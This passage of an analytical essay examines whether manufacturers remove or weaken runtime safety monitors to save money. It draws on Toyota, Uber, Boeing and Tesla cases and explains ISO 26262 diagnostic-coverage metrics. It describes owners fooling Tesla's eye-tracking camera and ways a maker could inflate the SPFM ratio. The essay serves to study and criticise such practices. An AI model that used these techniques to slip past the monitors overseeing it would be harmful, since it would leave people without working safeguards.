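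The single sensor clearly contributed to both crashes, but the effect of the missing alert is less certain. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the same sensor had already failed, and a third pilot helped the crew regain control. A working alert might have led mechanics to the sensor before the next crew took off. The alert seems less likely to have saved the Ethiopian Airlines flight, whose sensor failed shortly after take-off.

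### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto was a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in rear-end crashes. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair to each car, so it left the car as it was.

The 1973 Ford memo behind this story compared $137 million in costs with $49.5 million in benefits. But Ford wrote it to oppose a proposed federal rule about fuel leaks, and the figures covered rollovers, not rear-end crashes, for 12.5 million cars and light trucks, a year's sales for the whole industry. The memo valued each death at $200,000, which was the regulator's figure for the loss to society, not what Ford expected to pay in court. The law professor Gary Schwartz set out much of this in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*.

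Other evidence at a later trial did suggest that Ford had put off inexpensive improvements to save money. But those improvements were physical protection for the tank, not monitors, so the Pinto case is weak evidence about runtime oversight even if the accusation is true.

### Grading the evidence

| Gap in oversight | Monitor absent or weakened? | Documented as a way to save money? | Contributed to harm? |
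|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota: no error correction, poor watchdog | Yes | No, only outside experts' inference | Disputed |
| Uber: factory braking switched off | Yes | No, the companies cited technical conflicts | Very likely |
| Uber: one-second delay before braking | Yes | No, Uber cited false alarms | Possibly, by making the impact harder |
| Uber: one operator instead of two | Yes, a human monitor | Partly, Uber wanted more test cars | Probably |
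| Boeing: no comparison of sensors for MCAS | Yes | Only general pressure on costs | Yes |
| Boeing: pilots not told about MCAS | Yes, a human backup | Mostly, to avoid extra training | Probably |
| Boeing: sensor alert not working | Yes | Partly, Boeing delayed the repair | Possibly, in the first crash |

The evidence that cost was the reason for leaving out a safeguard is usually weaker than the other evidence. It is strongest where the safeguard was a person, perhaps because staffing and training have separate budgets, so people discuss the savings openly. An engineer who leaves a comparison out of software may never write down why.

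Outsiders also see a company's records only when a court or an official inquiry obtains them. Toyota settled hundreds of similar claims, and Bookout was the only one in which the throttle software went to trial. Ladkin noted soon afterwards that Barr's testimony was the only expert evidence from that trial that was public. The lack of documents about cost is therefore only weak evidence that cost didn't matter.

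### Accidents are a biased sample

These cases became famous because people died, so they are a poor guide to how makers usually behave. Suppose 1,000 products are made under cost pressure and 100 of them lose their monitors. If 5% of the products without monitors have an accident that makes the news, but only 0.5% of those with monitors do, the public will hear of 5 accidents without a monitor and 4.5 with one, on average. More than half of the famous accidents will involve a missing monitor, even though 90% of the products kept theirs.

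Products whose monitors worked are almost invisible, because nobody investigates a crash that didn't happen.

Famous cases could make the problem look more common than it is, but they could also make it look less common, because many missing monitors never cause an accident and others cause one that nobody traces to them. More than four in five 737 MAX aircraft flew without a working sensor alert, and Boeing acknowledged this publicly only after the first crash. If the Camry's software did cause accidents, restarting the car would have erased the evidence.

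The cases also come mostly from cars and aircraft, where officials investigate accidents and manufacturers are wealthy enough to be worth suing. If a $30 toy behaves dangerously because nothing checks its AI, its owner will probably throw it away rather than report it or sue.

### Cheaper products that kept their checks

Toyota's own cars provide the best counterexample. The 2005 Corolla had a check that could detect, while the car was running, an overflow of the stack, the area of memory where each software task stored temporary data. The more expensive 2005 Camry had no such check, although an overflow could overwrite other data and stop a task. Toyota told NASA that the Camry's software used at most 41% of the stack, but Barr's team calculated 94%. Barr also considered the watchdog in the 2005 Prius better than the Camry's.

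The Camry lacked a check that the cheaper Corolla had, so different engineering teams or suppliers seem a more likely explanation than saving money, though Barr doesn't give one. But this compares only one check in two cars, and it was chosen by an expert who was trying to show that Toyota could have done better. The Corolla may have lacked other checks that the Camry had.

Cost pressure also hardly affects the simplest monitors, such as a watchdog built into the processor, but these can't judge an AI's decisions.

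Nobody seems to have published a study that settles how often makers drop monitors to save money. Researchers would need to choose products before anything went wrong, for example by buying every delivery robot on sale in a given year. They would then record which monitors each robot had and whether those monitors worked, and compare the results with the robot's price and spare computing capacity. They would need to repeat this after software updates.

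Comparing the same product in different countries would also help, because its technology stays much the same while the law differs. Some car makers, for instance, left engine immobilizers out of many US models but fitted them where the law required it.

Without studies like these, the record shows only that even large companies with skilled engineers sometimes end up without important monitors while under commercial pressure. It doesn't show that most makers do, or that cost is usually the main reason. False alarms, conflicts between two systems and bad engineering explain at least as much of these cases as cost does. Ariane 5, where engineers relied on a wrong assumption about the rocket's speed, is similar.

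The cases also weaken the argument's first premise, that the monitor uses something the product is short of. Toyota's monitor chip had room for the missing check, and Boeing's aircraft already carried the second sensor. Making monitors use fewer resources would not have helped in either case, because neither company had someone whose job was to ask whether the check was there and who had the authority to delay the product until it was.

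## How ISO 26262 sets diagnostic coverage

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, makes someone responsible for asking whether a safety check is present. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could fail dangerously, look up what share of those failures their monitors must detect, and calculate whether the design meets that target. The target doesn't depend on the budget, so the standard is a good test of whether a requirement can keep a monitor in a design when the computer has no spare capacity or parts are expensive.

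The first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, too late to apply to the 2005 Camry. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2018), published the current edition and has since marked it for revision. The standard covers mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, so it excludes phones, toys and home robots. It deals only with malfunctions, where hardware or software departs from what its designers intended. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that two companion documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, cover AI that works as designed but still misreads a scene.

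### From hazard to ASIL

In a car with electric power steering, a motor adds to the force the driver applies. Before choosing any hardware, engineers describe what the steering should do and then ask what could happen if it went wrong.

In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues looked for hazards in steering systems for the US Department of Transportation. They used two methods independently, so that one might catch what the other missed. In the first, they considered how each function could deviate from what was intended, such as a sensor reporting the driver's effort in the opposite direction. In the second, they looked for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as turning the rear wheels when nobody has asked for it.

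A hazard analysis found four possible hazards for ordinary power steering and six for steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Either system could make the car swerve when the driver hasn't steered. But an electronic failure can cause a complete loss of steering only in steer-by-wire, because with power steering the driver can still turn the wheels with more effort.

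Engineers then grade each hazard in each driving situation where it could cause harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains the three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the car is in that situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0, where drivers can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where an average driver would find that difficult or impossible.

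If none of the three is zero, engineers can add them up to find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL:

| Severity + exposure + controllability | Grade |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less, or any score of zero | QM |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary good engineering is enough. A sudden swerve at motorway speed might score S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If the motor were weak enough for most drivers to resist, the controllability score might fall to C2 and the grade to ASIL C. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, only one gives ASIL D, and half give QM. The scores depend on judgement, so a maker has some room to argue for a lower grade.

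Hazards get a higher ASIL when a car drives itself. Schildbach expects most of them to be rated C3 for controllability, since the person inside may be unable to intervene. A fatal hazard in an everyday situation would be ASIL B if nearly every driver could handle it (C1), but ASIL D if nobody could.

Cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision fall in between. Becker and colleagues consider engaged and disengaged drivers separately, because studies have found that people struggle to stay alert when they only watch. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker that relies on the driver as a backup therefore has to justify that assumption when grading hazards.

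### From safety goal to monitor

For each hazardous event, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the motor must not turn the wheels without a command". The goal inherits the event's ASIL, and so do the requirements that engineers derive from the goal, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes.

The first requirements describe functions the car must perform, such as detecting unwanted motor force and cutting the motor's power. The next set assigns these functions to parts of the design, and the last divides them between hardware and software. A part that serves several requirements takes the highest ASIL among them, so even a cheap sensor becomes an ASIL D part if an ASIL D goal depends on it.

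For hardware, engineers list each part's failure modes, the ways it can fail. A processor can calculate a wrong result, memory can lose a bit, and a sensor connection can freeze on its last reading. They assign a safety mechanism to each failure mode that could violate a safety goal. Lockstep could cover the processor, error correction the memory, and comparison with a second sensor the frozen reading.

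*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) follows one failure mode in a power steering system. A chip called the H-bridge driver controls the current to the motor. If it lets through too much, the motor can turn the wheels by itself. The safety mechanism compares the measured current with the current the computer commanded, and opens a relay to cut the motor's power if the difference is implausible. The mechanism consists of the current sensors, the computer, the comparison software and the relay, so removing any one disables it.

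The mechanism also has to respond within the fault tolerant time interval. If it detects a fault but responds too late, ISO allows it to stay in the design but gives it no credit in the safety calculations. The delivery cart had 250 milliseconds to start braking, so a check slowed to once every 300 milliseconds would get no credit. A maker can't save processor time by running a check too rarely and still count it.

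The percentages below apply only to hardware. Software doesn't wear out or fail at random, so the standard sets no percentage of software failures that a monitor must catch. Instead, the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the software, and which protective methods they should consider. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives an example from the first edition, which highly recommended graceful degradation, in which a system continues with reduced functions, for handling errors at ASIL C. At ASIL D, it also highly recommended an independent parallel system.

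### Fault classes and diagnostic coverage

How much a hardware fault counts against a design depends on what it can do and whether anything catches it. Munir (2017), in *Safety Assessment and Design of Dependable Cybercars*, sets out the classes:

- A safe fault does not noticeably increase the chance of violating a safety goal.
- A single-point fault violates a safety goal by itself, in a part that no safety mechanism protects.
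- A residual fault also violates a safety goal by itself. The part has a safety mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't cover this fault.
- A latent fault does no harm alone, but neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it, so it can combine with a second fault later.

A relay stuck closed in the steering system is a latent fault. The car steers normally, and nobody knows that the relay can no longer cut the power.

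Diagnostic coverage measures how much a safety mechanism catches. In the standard's vocabulary, ISO (2018) defines it as the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate, or of one failure mode's rate, that the mechanism detects or controls. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, the number of failures expected in a billion operating hours, and write them as λ. For dangerous failures:

diagnostic coverage = λ detected or controlled ÷ λ total

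λ residual = λ total × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

In Compliance estimates that the H-bridge driver has 28 FIT of dangerous overcurrent failures and that the current check covers 90% of them. The check therefore misses 2.8 FIT and catches the other 25.2, unless the check itself has already failed. Safe faults don't normally count towards coverage, so a maker can't improve the figure by including harmless failures.

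The standard sorts safety mechanisms into three classes of diagnostic coverage: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). Munir puts software self-tests in the low class, watchdogs in the medium class, and circuits that compare two results in the high class. One extra check bit gives memory only low coverage, while error-detection codes or a second copy of the data can give higher coverage.

These ratings come from an annex that offers guidance, not requirements, so the maker has to justify the figure for its own design. One way is to cause faults deliberately and count how many the mechanism catches. *HCCA-SAFE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system that can make a point in a chip design stick at 0, stick at 1 or flip briefly. Three faults at each of 48,126 points make 144,378 possible faults. On one processor design, the system ran 2,123 times as fast as a software simulation,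 which suggests that simulation, the ordinary method, can be very slow.

### The targets

Coverage describes one mechanism, but the targets apply to all the hardware behind a safety goal. The single-point fault metric, or SPFM, is the share of the failure rate that cannot cause a dangerous failure on its own:

SPFM = 1 − (sum of single-point and residual failure rates) ÷ (sum of all failure rates)

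The latent-fault metric, or LFM, takes the faults that remain and measures how many of them would not stay hidden:

LFM = 1 − (sum of latent failure rates) ÷ (sum of all failure rates − single-point and residual failure rates)

A third figure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), limits the absolute rate at which these failures violate the safety goal. It includes combinations of faults as well as single faults.

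| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Hourly failure limit | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The standard's instructions for turning these targets into hardware requirements apply to "ASIL (B), C, and D". ISO explains that the brackets mean the instructions are recommended rather than required at ASIL B. The targets are therefore a weaker reason to keep a monitor at ASIL B, and ASIL A has no targets. ISO also lets makers examine each possible cause of a violation separately instead of meeting the hourly limit.

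The percentages and the hourly limit prevent different kinds of evasion. Suppose a maker fits no monitors but buys parts so reliable that the whole system has only 5 FIT of dangerous failures. The system meets the ASIL D hourly limit, but its SPFM is 0%, so better parts alone can't replace a monitor.

The SPFM has the opposite weakness, since a maker can improve it by adding well-protected hardware. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, by Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, analyses a small memory buffer with error correction. The buffer's SPFM rose from 90.6% with 16 entries to 97.2% with 1,024, enough for ASIL C, because most of the added circuitry was protected memory. But the unprotected control circuits grew too, and the paper's fault counts imply that about 18 times as many dangerous faults would go uncaught. The larger buffer therefore does worse against the hourly limit, despite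 its higher SPFM.

### A worked example

Suppose a steering computer has an ASIL D safety goal and three parts. The failure rates are invented and, to keep the sums simple, every failure counts as dangerous.

| Part | Failure rate | Diagnostic coverage | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 100 FIT | 99% | 1.0 FIT |
| Memory | 80 FIT | 99% | 0.8 FIT |
| Sensor interface | 20 FIT | 90% | 2.0 FIT |
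| Total | 200 FIT | | 3.8 FIT |

The SPFM is 1 − 3.8 ÷ 200, or 98.1%. That would be enough for ASIL C but not for ASIL D, even though 3.8 FIT is well below the hourly limit of 10. The sensor interface causes a tenth of the failures but more than half of the missed ones.

If the engineers raise the coverage of the interface's check to 99%, it misses only 0.2 FIT. The total falls to 2.0 FIT and the SPFM reaches 99.0%, which exactly meets the target.

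Suppose the computer is short of memory, and someone proposes switching off error correction in the original design to free the space taken by its check bits. All 80 FIT of memory failures would become single-point faults, raising the total to 83 FIT and lowering the SPFM to 58.5%, far below even the 90% target for ASIL B. If half a million of these cars each drove for an hour a day, they would have about 15 dangerous failures a year, compared with about two every three years in the original design. At ASIL B and C, the changed design would miss the SPFM target but still meet the hourly limit, which is above 83 FIT.

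In this example, ASIL D allows only 2 FIT out of 200 to go undetected, and the interface's original check alone missed 2 FIT. To keep that check, the maker would have needed perfect coverage of the processor and memory.

At ASIL C the allowance is 6 FIT, so a maker could weaken the interface's check from 90% to 79% coverage and still pass. The SPFM prevents cuts below the target but doesn't discourage cuts down to it. Munir advises makers to control costs by building in only as much dependability as the system requires.

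### When the monitor fails

Monitors are hardware too, and they break. If nobody notices, the car continues to work until the fault that the monitor should have caught.

Suppose the monitoring circuits in the improved steering computer have a failure rate of 30 FIT. None of their faults is dangerous alone, but each disables a check. The total failure rate is now 230 FIT, of which 2 FIT are residual faults. If nothing tests the monitors, all 30 FIT are latent, and the LFM is 1 − 30 ÷ 228, or 86.8%, which is below the 90% target for ASIL D. This calculation assumes that the computer reports every fault the monitors catch.

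A self-test each time the car starts would fix this. Even with low coverage of 60%, it would leave only 12 FIT latent and raise the LFM to 94.7%. The test uses no processor time while the car is moving, which helps if the computer has no spare capacity. Under ISO 26262, one test per drive (from switching on to switching off) is acceptable for ASIL C and D goals, unless the safety plan sets a different interval.

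In the steering system described in *In Compliance*, the computer checks at each start that the relay can open and close. The test might miss a fault, or the relay might fail later in the same drive, so the calculation includes both possibilities. Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* gives a simpler example, a circuit that continuously checks whether a power supply stays between 4.5 and 5.5 volts. Since this circuit could also fail, designers usually give it a self-test.

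A broken monitor can also cause harm directly. Error correction changes data, so a fault in the correcting circuit can corrupt correct data. In the 16-entry buffer that Grosse and colleagues studied, the decoding and correction circuit accounted for more than half of the unprotected faults. On a cautious first estimate, the buffer's SPFM was only 85.4%, although error correction covered 99.9% of faults in the memory itself.

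A closer analysis raised this to 90.6% without any change to the buffer. About half of the decoder's faults could not violate the safety goal, and existing checks would catch over a third of the rest. Most of the paper's contributors worked for OneSpin, which sells software for this kind of analysis. Such an analysis can spare a maker from buying hardware it doesn't need. It also means that a design can cross the ASIL B threshold through better analysis alone, so it matters who reviews that analysis.

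Grosse and colleagues also tested the error-correction circuit of a general-purpose microcontroller. The circuit sends one warning signal for errors it can correct and another for errors it can only detect. When the system monitored both signals instead of only the one for uncorrectable errors, coverage of latent faults in the active part of the decoder rose from 15.7% to 47.7%. A manufacturer could get this increase by monitoring a signal the chip already provides.

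### Why the target resists cost cutting

Unlike the break-even condition, ISO 26262's target doesn't depend on what a monitor costs or saves the maker. The severity, exposure and controllability scores describe the danger to people, and they don't change when memory prices triple or a new feature fills the processor. They also don't depend on how much of the harm the maker would pay for, so a company with $2 million in assets faces the same target as Toyota. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025) explains that if failures occur more often than the ASIL permits, the system poses an unreasonable risk where its makers intend to use it.

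The maker can still save money, but it has to find a cheaper way to meet the target. In the worked example, it could replace the memory protection with a less expensive form that also achieved 99%. Removing the protection would lower the metric from 98.1% to 58.5%.

The standard also makes it harder to remove a safety mechanism by accident. Each mechanism traces back through the requirements to a safety goal, so an engineer looking for spare processor time can find out why a check exists before deleting it. Ariane 5's source code did not explain why three of its variables were unprotected. ISO 26262 also requires the people responsible for hardware and for software to jointly verify the description of how the two depend on each other, which should help with the uncoordinated changes that Rasmussen warned about.

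Engineers keep an approved version of the design and its safety documents, and they reopen the analysis to assess later changes against it. *ACCESS* (2024) describes software that recalculates the SPFM whenever someone edits the failure analysis, and warns the team if the result misses the target. If the delivery cart's makers had worked this way, raising its top speed would have required them to check whether the monitor was still fast enough for the new braking deadline.

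New Electronics, a trade magazine, describes the failure analysis as slow and costly even for ASIL B, and says start-ups struggle to hire the experts. The cost probably discourages teams from removing monitors late in a project, because a team that removes one to save a few dollars per car must pay to redo the analysis. But it also discourages improvements and gives small companies a reason to want a lower ASIL from the start.

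ISO also permits a maker to depart from the requirement if the maker gives a rationale and has it evaluated. In Compliance warns that the failure-rate data behind the numbers vary widely and that analysts tend to treat failures as independent when they aren't. It regards the calculation as a record of the analyst's best understanding, not as proof of safety. An SPFM might rise from 98.1% to 99% because someone found a better check or a more favourable source for the failure rates.

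Even so, the maker has to write an argument that someone else can examine. In the Toyota and Boeing cases, investigators had to work out years later why a check was missing.

### Cheaper ways to comply

A product maker that needs lockstep, error correction and self-tests can buy chips that already include them. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) describes off-the-shelf microcontrollers for ASIL D systems, whose built-in monitors give very high coverage of all the hardware that runs software. The chip maker spreads the cost of design and analysis over every chip it sells. The chip maker also lists what the buyer must still provide, such as an external check on the power supply and software that uses the built-in monitors correctly.

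Schildbach gives the example of a chip whose manual lists a dangerous failure rate of 3 FIT. For an ASIL D goal with a limit of 10 FIT, that leaves a little under 7 for the sensors, wiring and everything else. Buying such a chip can cost a maker less than achieving good coverage alone, but the maker still has to leave the monitors switched on.

If two sufficiently independent parts can each meet the same safety requirement, ASIL decomposition lets the maker give each a lower grade than one part would need alone. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, an ASIL C and an ASIL A, or an ASIL D and a QM. Munir notes that this can lower production costs, since parts with lower grades usually cost less to develop.

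Because of the split between ASIL D and QM, a monitor can save the carmaker money. Suppose an AI function keeps the car in its lane, and a small monitor prevents it from turning the wheel too far or too fast. For the goal of preventing a violent swerve, the monitor could carry ASIL D and the AI function could be QM. If the AI function has 500,000 lines of code, the monitor has 10,000, and ASIL D adds $40 to the cost of each line (all invented figures), developing only the monitor to ASIL D adds $400,000. Without the monitor, the carmaker would have to bring the AI function up to ASIL D, which would add $20 million. Even then it might not succeed, because according to Schildbach it is difficult to verify that machine learning meets a safety goal set in advance.

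In this case, keeping the monitor is cheaper than removing it. A manager who removed it to free some processor time would need $20 million and perhaps a solution to an open research problem.

But decomposition does not lower the hardware targets. ISO states that it doesn't apply to the requirements on random hardware failures, so an ASIL D goal still needs an SPFM of 99%, an LFM of 90% and fewer than 10 FIT. The independent reviews, audits and assessments also stay at the original grade. A second channel can still help the design reach the hardware targets, because a failure in one channel isn't dangerous if the other catches it.

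The two parts must also be independent enough that one event is unlikely to disable both. ISO's examples of such events are a shared power supply delivering too high a voltage to two microcontrollers, a flood in a compartment that holds two computers, and one program corrupting memory that another uses. In the 2005 Camry, Task X ran both the throttle and its fail-safes, so the car would have had trouble meeting this requirement. Writing the software twice may not help much, since Schildbach cites studies in which independent teams were likely to make the same errors.

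Each part must also be able to meet the requirement alone. A supervisor that limits how sharply the car can turn could meet a requirement to prevent violent swerves, but not one to avoid pedestrians the AI has failed to see.

**Freedom from interference** lets a maker run a monitor and less critical software on the same computer. By default, all software on a computer must meet the highest ASIL of anything on it. A music player that shared a processor with the steering supervisor would therefore have to meet ASIL D, unless the maker showed that the player couldn't disrupt the supervisor.

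Schildbach lists three ways in which software can interfere, and a protection against each. One program could overwrite another's memory, so a hardware unit blocks each program from accessing memory outside its own area. A program could take too much processor time, so a central watchdog checks that every task runs in the right order and for its allotted time. Software that handles messages between computers could corrupt them, so the sender adds information that lets the receiver detect changes.

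The rule about processor time matters on crowded computers, where the AI can take time from the monitor that checks it. A maker that claims freedom from interference for an ASIL D monitor has to rule this out. If the monitor needs 10 milliseconds in every 50, all other software has to fit into the remaining 40, including any features the maker adds after the sale.

Sharing a computer this way is cheaper than buying a second one, but the maker must reserve enough time for the monitor's slowest run, and other safety software usually can't rely on the time the monitor leaves unused. Sharing also becomes harder to justify as car makers move functions from many small computers to a few large ones. Schildbach considers freedom from interference a big challenge in such designs, and *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) points out that the central computer becomes a single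 point of failure unless the maker adds redundancy.

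## Where the automotive structure gives way

The targets in ISO 26262 don't change when memory gets expensive or a processor runs out of capacity. But a maker may be able to give a hazard a lower grade, or raise a percentage without making the car safer. The targets also don't cover an AI's mistakes, and a design that met them when the car was sold may not meet them after an update.

### The driver as a monitor

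When a fault could kill someone in an everyday situation, its ASIL grade depends on how many drivers could avoid the harm. ISO 26262 rates the hazard C1 if at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid it, C2 if at least 90% can, and C3 if fewer can. C3 leads to ASIL D and C1 to ASIL B. If the hardware has 200 FIT of dangerous failures, ASIL D allows 2 FIT to go undetected. ASIL B allows 20 FIT, a limit the standard recommends but does not require.

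The driver is therefore a monitor that costs the maker nothing. Engineers can lower a hazard's grade by citing the driver, but not by citing a safety mechanism inside the system they are grading.

Counting on the driver to correct a fault makes sense for ordinary power steering. A driver who is already holding the wheel immediately feels a weak, unwanted pull and resists it. If the standard ignored this, carmakers would have to build ASIL D hardware to guard against faults that rarely hurt anyone.

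The automotive structure makes less sense when the car steers itself and the driver only watches. The standard's guidance on controllability assumes a driver who is fit to drive, trained and obeying the law, and people who supervise a machine for weeks tend to stop fitting that description. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, and MIT. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation spent a month with a 2020 Tesla that checked for force on the steering wheel. They triggered 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles.

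Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how soon they needed to nudge the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off more often around each reminder. Anyone counting only the escalated warnings would have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

In the other study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. The group with the newest software was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were over twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the same Volvo system as at the start. These studies had small samples and measured attention, not crashes.

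NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two 2024 crashes in which Fords steering themselves at over 70 mph at night hit stationary cars, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In each case, the vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary car, so an attentive driver could perhaps have done the same.

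Both Fords had a camera watching the driver. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's screen, but each brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer. In Philadelphia, where the driver was also speeding and impaired, the camera could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

### How Tesla relaxed its driver monitoring

Tesla's first big change was arguably an improvement. Tesla North's *2024.15.5 Release Notes* (2024) reports that in June 2024, FSD version 12.4.1 replaced the steering-wheel prompt with a cabin camera that needed a view of the driver's eyes. About half of the warnings in the IIHS study went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough, so the old check raised many false alarms.

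Tesla then loosened the camera check. Singh reports in *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9* that a Tesla vice president confirmed one such change in May 2025, which Tesla had not documented. Owners had complained that even a glance at the screen set off a warning. Some switched FSD off to type in a destination while steering by hand, which is clearly worse than typing while the car steers.

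In December 2025, an owner asked Musk about texting with FSD on, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, he confirmed that version 14.3.3 would nag drivers significantly less (Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release*).

A Teslarati reporter then scrolled through a phone for 80 seconds without an alert. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 2.4 kilometres in that time. For comparison, EU rules require a warning when a driver steering unaided at 50 km/h or more looks down for 3.5 seconds.

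The reporter had used FSD's Standard driving style. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026) describes a slightly later build, in which a faster style triggered a warning after the driver had used the car's screen for about 31 seconds, and the most aggressive style triggered one sooner. Tesla may therefore be adjusting how soon it warns drivers to the risk of each style, although one reporter's drives are weak evidence.

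These changes are hard for outsiders to follow. Tesla announced more sensitive monitoring in the later build's release notes, and said it had been active since the first build in May. But the first build's notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, list it as an upcoming improvement.

Meanwhile, owners learned to fool the camera. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of drivers sleeping, playing video games and boasting that they had beaten the eye tracking. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) lists sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owner among the tricks. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." NBC found 43 videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep or distracted. The US regulator's investigation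 covers 3.2 million cars with FSD, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026), so the videos don't show how common this is.

Tesla still tells drivers to pay attention. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print required an attentive driver in November 2026, even in an advertisement featuring a 93-year-old. Topka (2025), who runs the regulator's defects office, had asked Tesla to reconcile this position with its public statements, and was also concerned that a new feature would encourage drowsy drivers to switch FSD on.

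A shortage of computing power doesn't explain any of this. The camera was already in the car, and allowing a longer glance saves almost no processing. Tesla and its supporters instead cite annoyed customers and better software, so this is a clear case of a maker weakening a monitor because of its false alarms.

Better software is a serious defence of looser monitoring. Suppose drivers used to catch 99% of the AI's dangerous mistakes but catch only 75% under looser monitoring. If the mistakes also become 25 times rarer, the number that nobody catches stays the same. Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions for version 15, which reached its first users in November 2026. But Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla doesn't give the starting rate. Drivers also intervene less when they are looking at a phone, so interventions could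 fall even if the software hasn't improved.

Better driving software doesn't make the computer fail less often. If drivers also caught only 75% of the computer's hardware failures, the hazard would be C3 instead of C1, and hardware that met the ASIL B targets when the car was sold would now have to meet the ASIL D ones.

ISO 26262 does require engineers to take foreseeable misuse into account, and after 43 videos, a sleeping driver is foreseeable. But carmakers rarely publish their controllability scores, so outsiders can't tell what kind of driver Tesla assumed.

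### Harmless failures in the ratio

A maker can raise the single-point fault metric (SPFM) by adding harmless failures, because they count in the total used to calculate it. They don't count towards a monitor's diagnostic coverage.

The steering computer in the earlier example had 200 FIT of failures, of which its checks missed 3.8. Its SPFM was 98.1%, just short of the 99% target for ASIL D. Suppose the maker adds circuits to the safety-related hardware, and these circuits have 180 FIT of failures, all harmless. The checks still miss 3.8 FIT, but the total is now 380, so the SPFM rises to 99.0% even though the computer fails almost twice as often and is no safer.

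This trick works only for small shortfalls. With error correction switched off, the same computer had 83 FIT of undetected dangerous failures. To reach 99%, its total failure rate would have to be 8,300 FIT, over 40 times the original figure, and the 83 FIT would still exceed the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. The standard also excludes hardware that can't contribute significantly to the hazard, such as the car's radio.

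Reclassifying failures is easier than adding them. The example treated every failure as dangerous. If engineers show that half of each part's failures are harmless, the checks miss only 1.9 FIT out of 200, and the SPFM rises to 99.05% with no change to the hardware. The computer was then safer than it had seemed, unless the analysis is wrong, in which case the maker has avoided paying for a better check.

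IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 developed, has a similar ratio called the safe failure fraction. It counts harmless failures and detected dangerous ones together:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) ÷ all failures

Critics object that this can reward unreliable equipment. For example, two controllers might each have 50 FIT of undetected dangerous failures. One has 200 FIT of other failures, so its fraction is 80%. The other has 450 FIT, mostly because it often shuts the machine down for no reason, so its fraction is 90%. For complex electronics without a backup, IEC 61508 limits the first controller to the lowest of four safety levels and the second to the next level up.

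The criticism matters more for IEC 61508 because the fraction helps decide how much backup hardware a system needs, and a higher fraction can remove the need for a second channel. The 2010 edition excludes failures that have no effect on the safety function, and also lets makers determine the backup hardware from reliability data on equipment in use. ISO 26262 still counts harmless failures of safety-related parts, but a maker with a high SPFM must still meet every other requirement. Both standards also limit the absolute rate of dangerous failures, which protects better against padding.

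### AI errors on healthy hardware

ISO 26262's percentages cover only hardware faults, but an AI can fail to see a pedestrian while all its hardware works perfectly. If it made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 hours (an invented figure), its rate would be 100,000 FIT. A steering computer that just meets the ASIL D target in the earlier example leaves 2 FIT undetected. The AI's mistakes would be 50,000 times as frequent as those undetected faults, but the SPFM would still be 99%.

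In the standard's defence, it was never meant to cover such errors. A separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver sleeping behind sunglasses.

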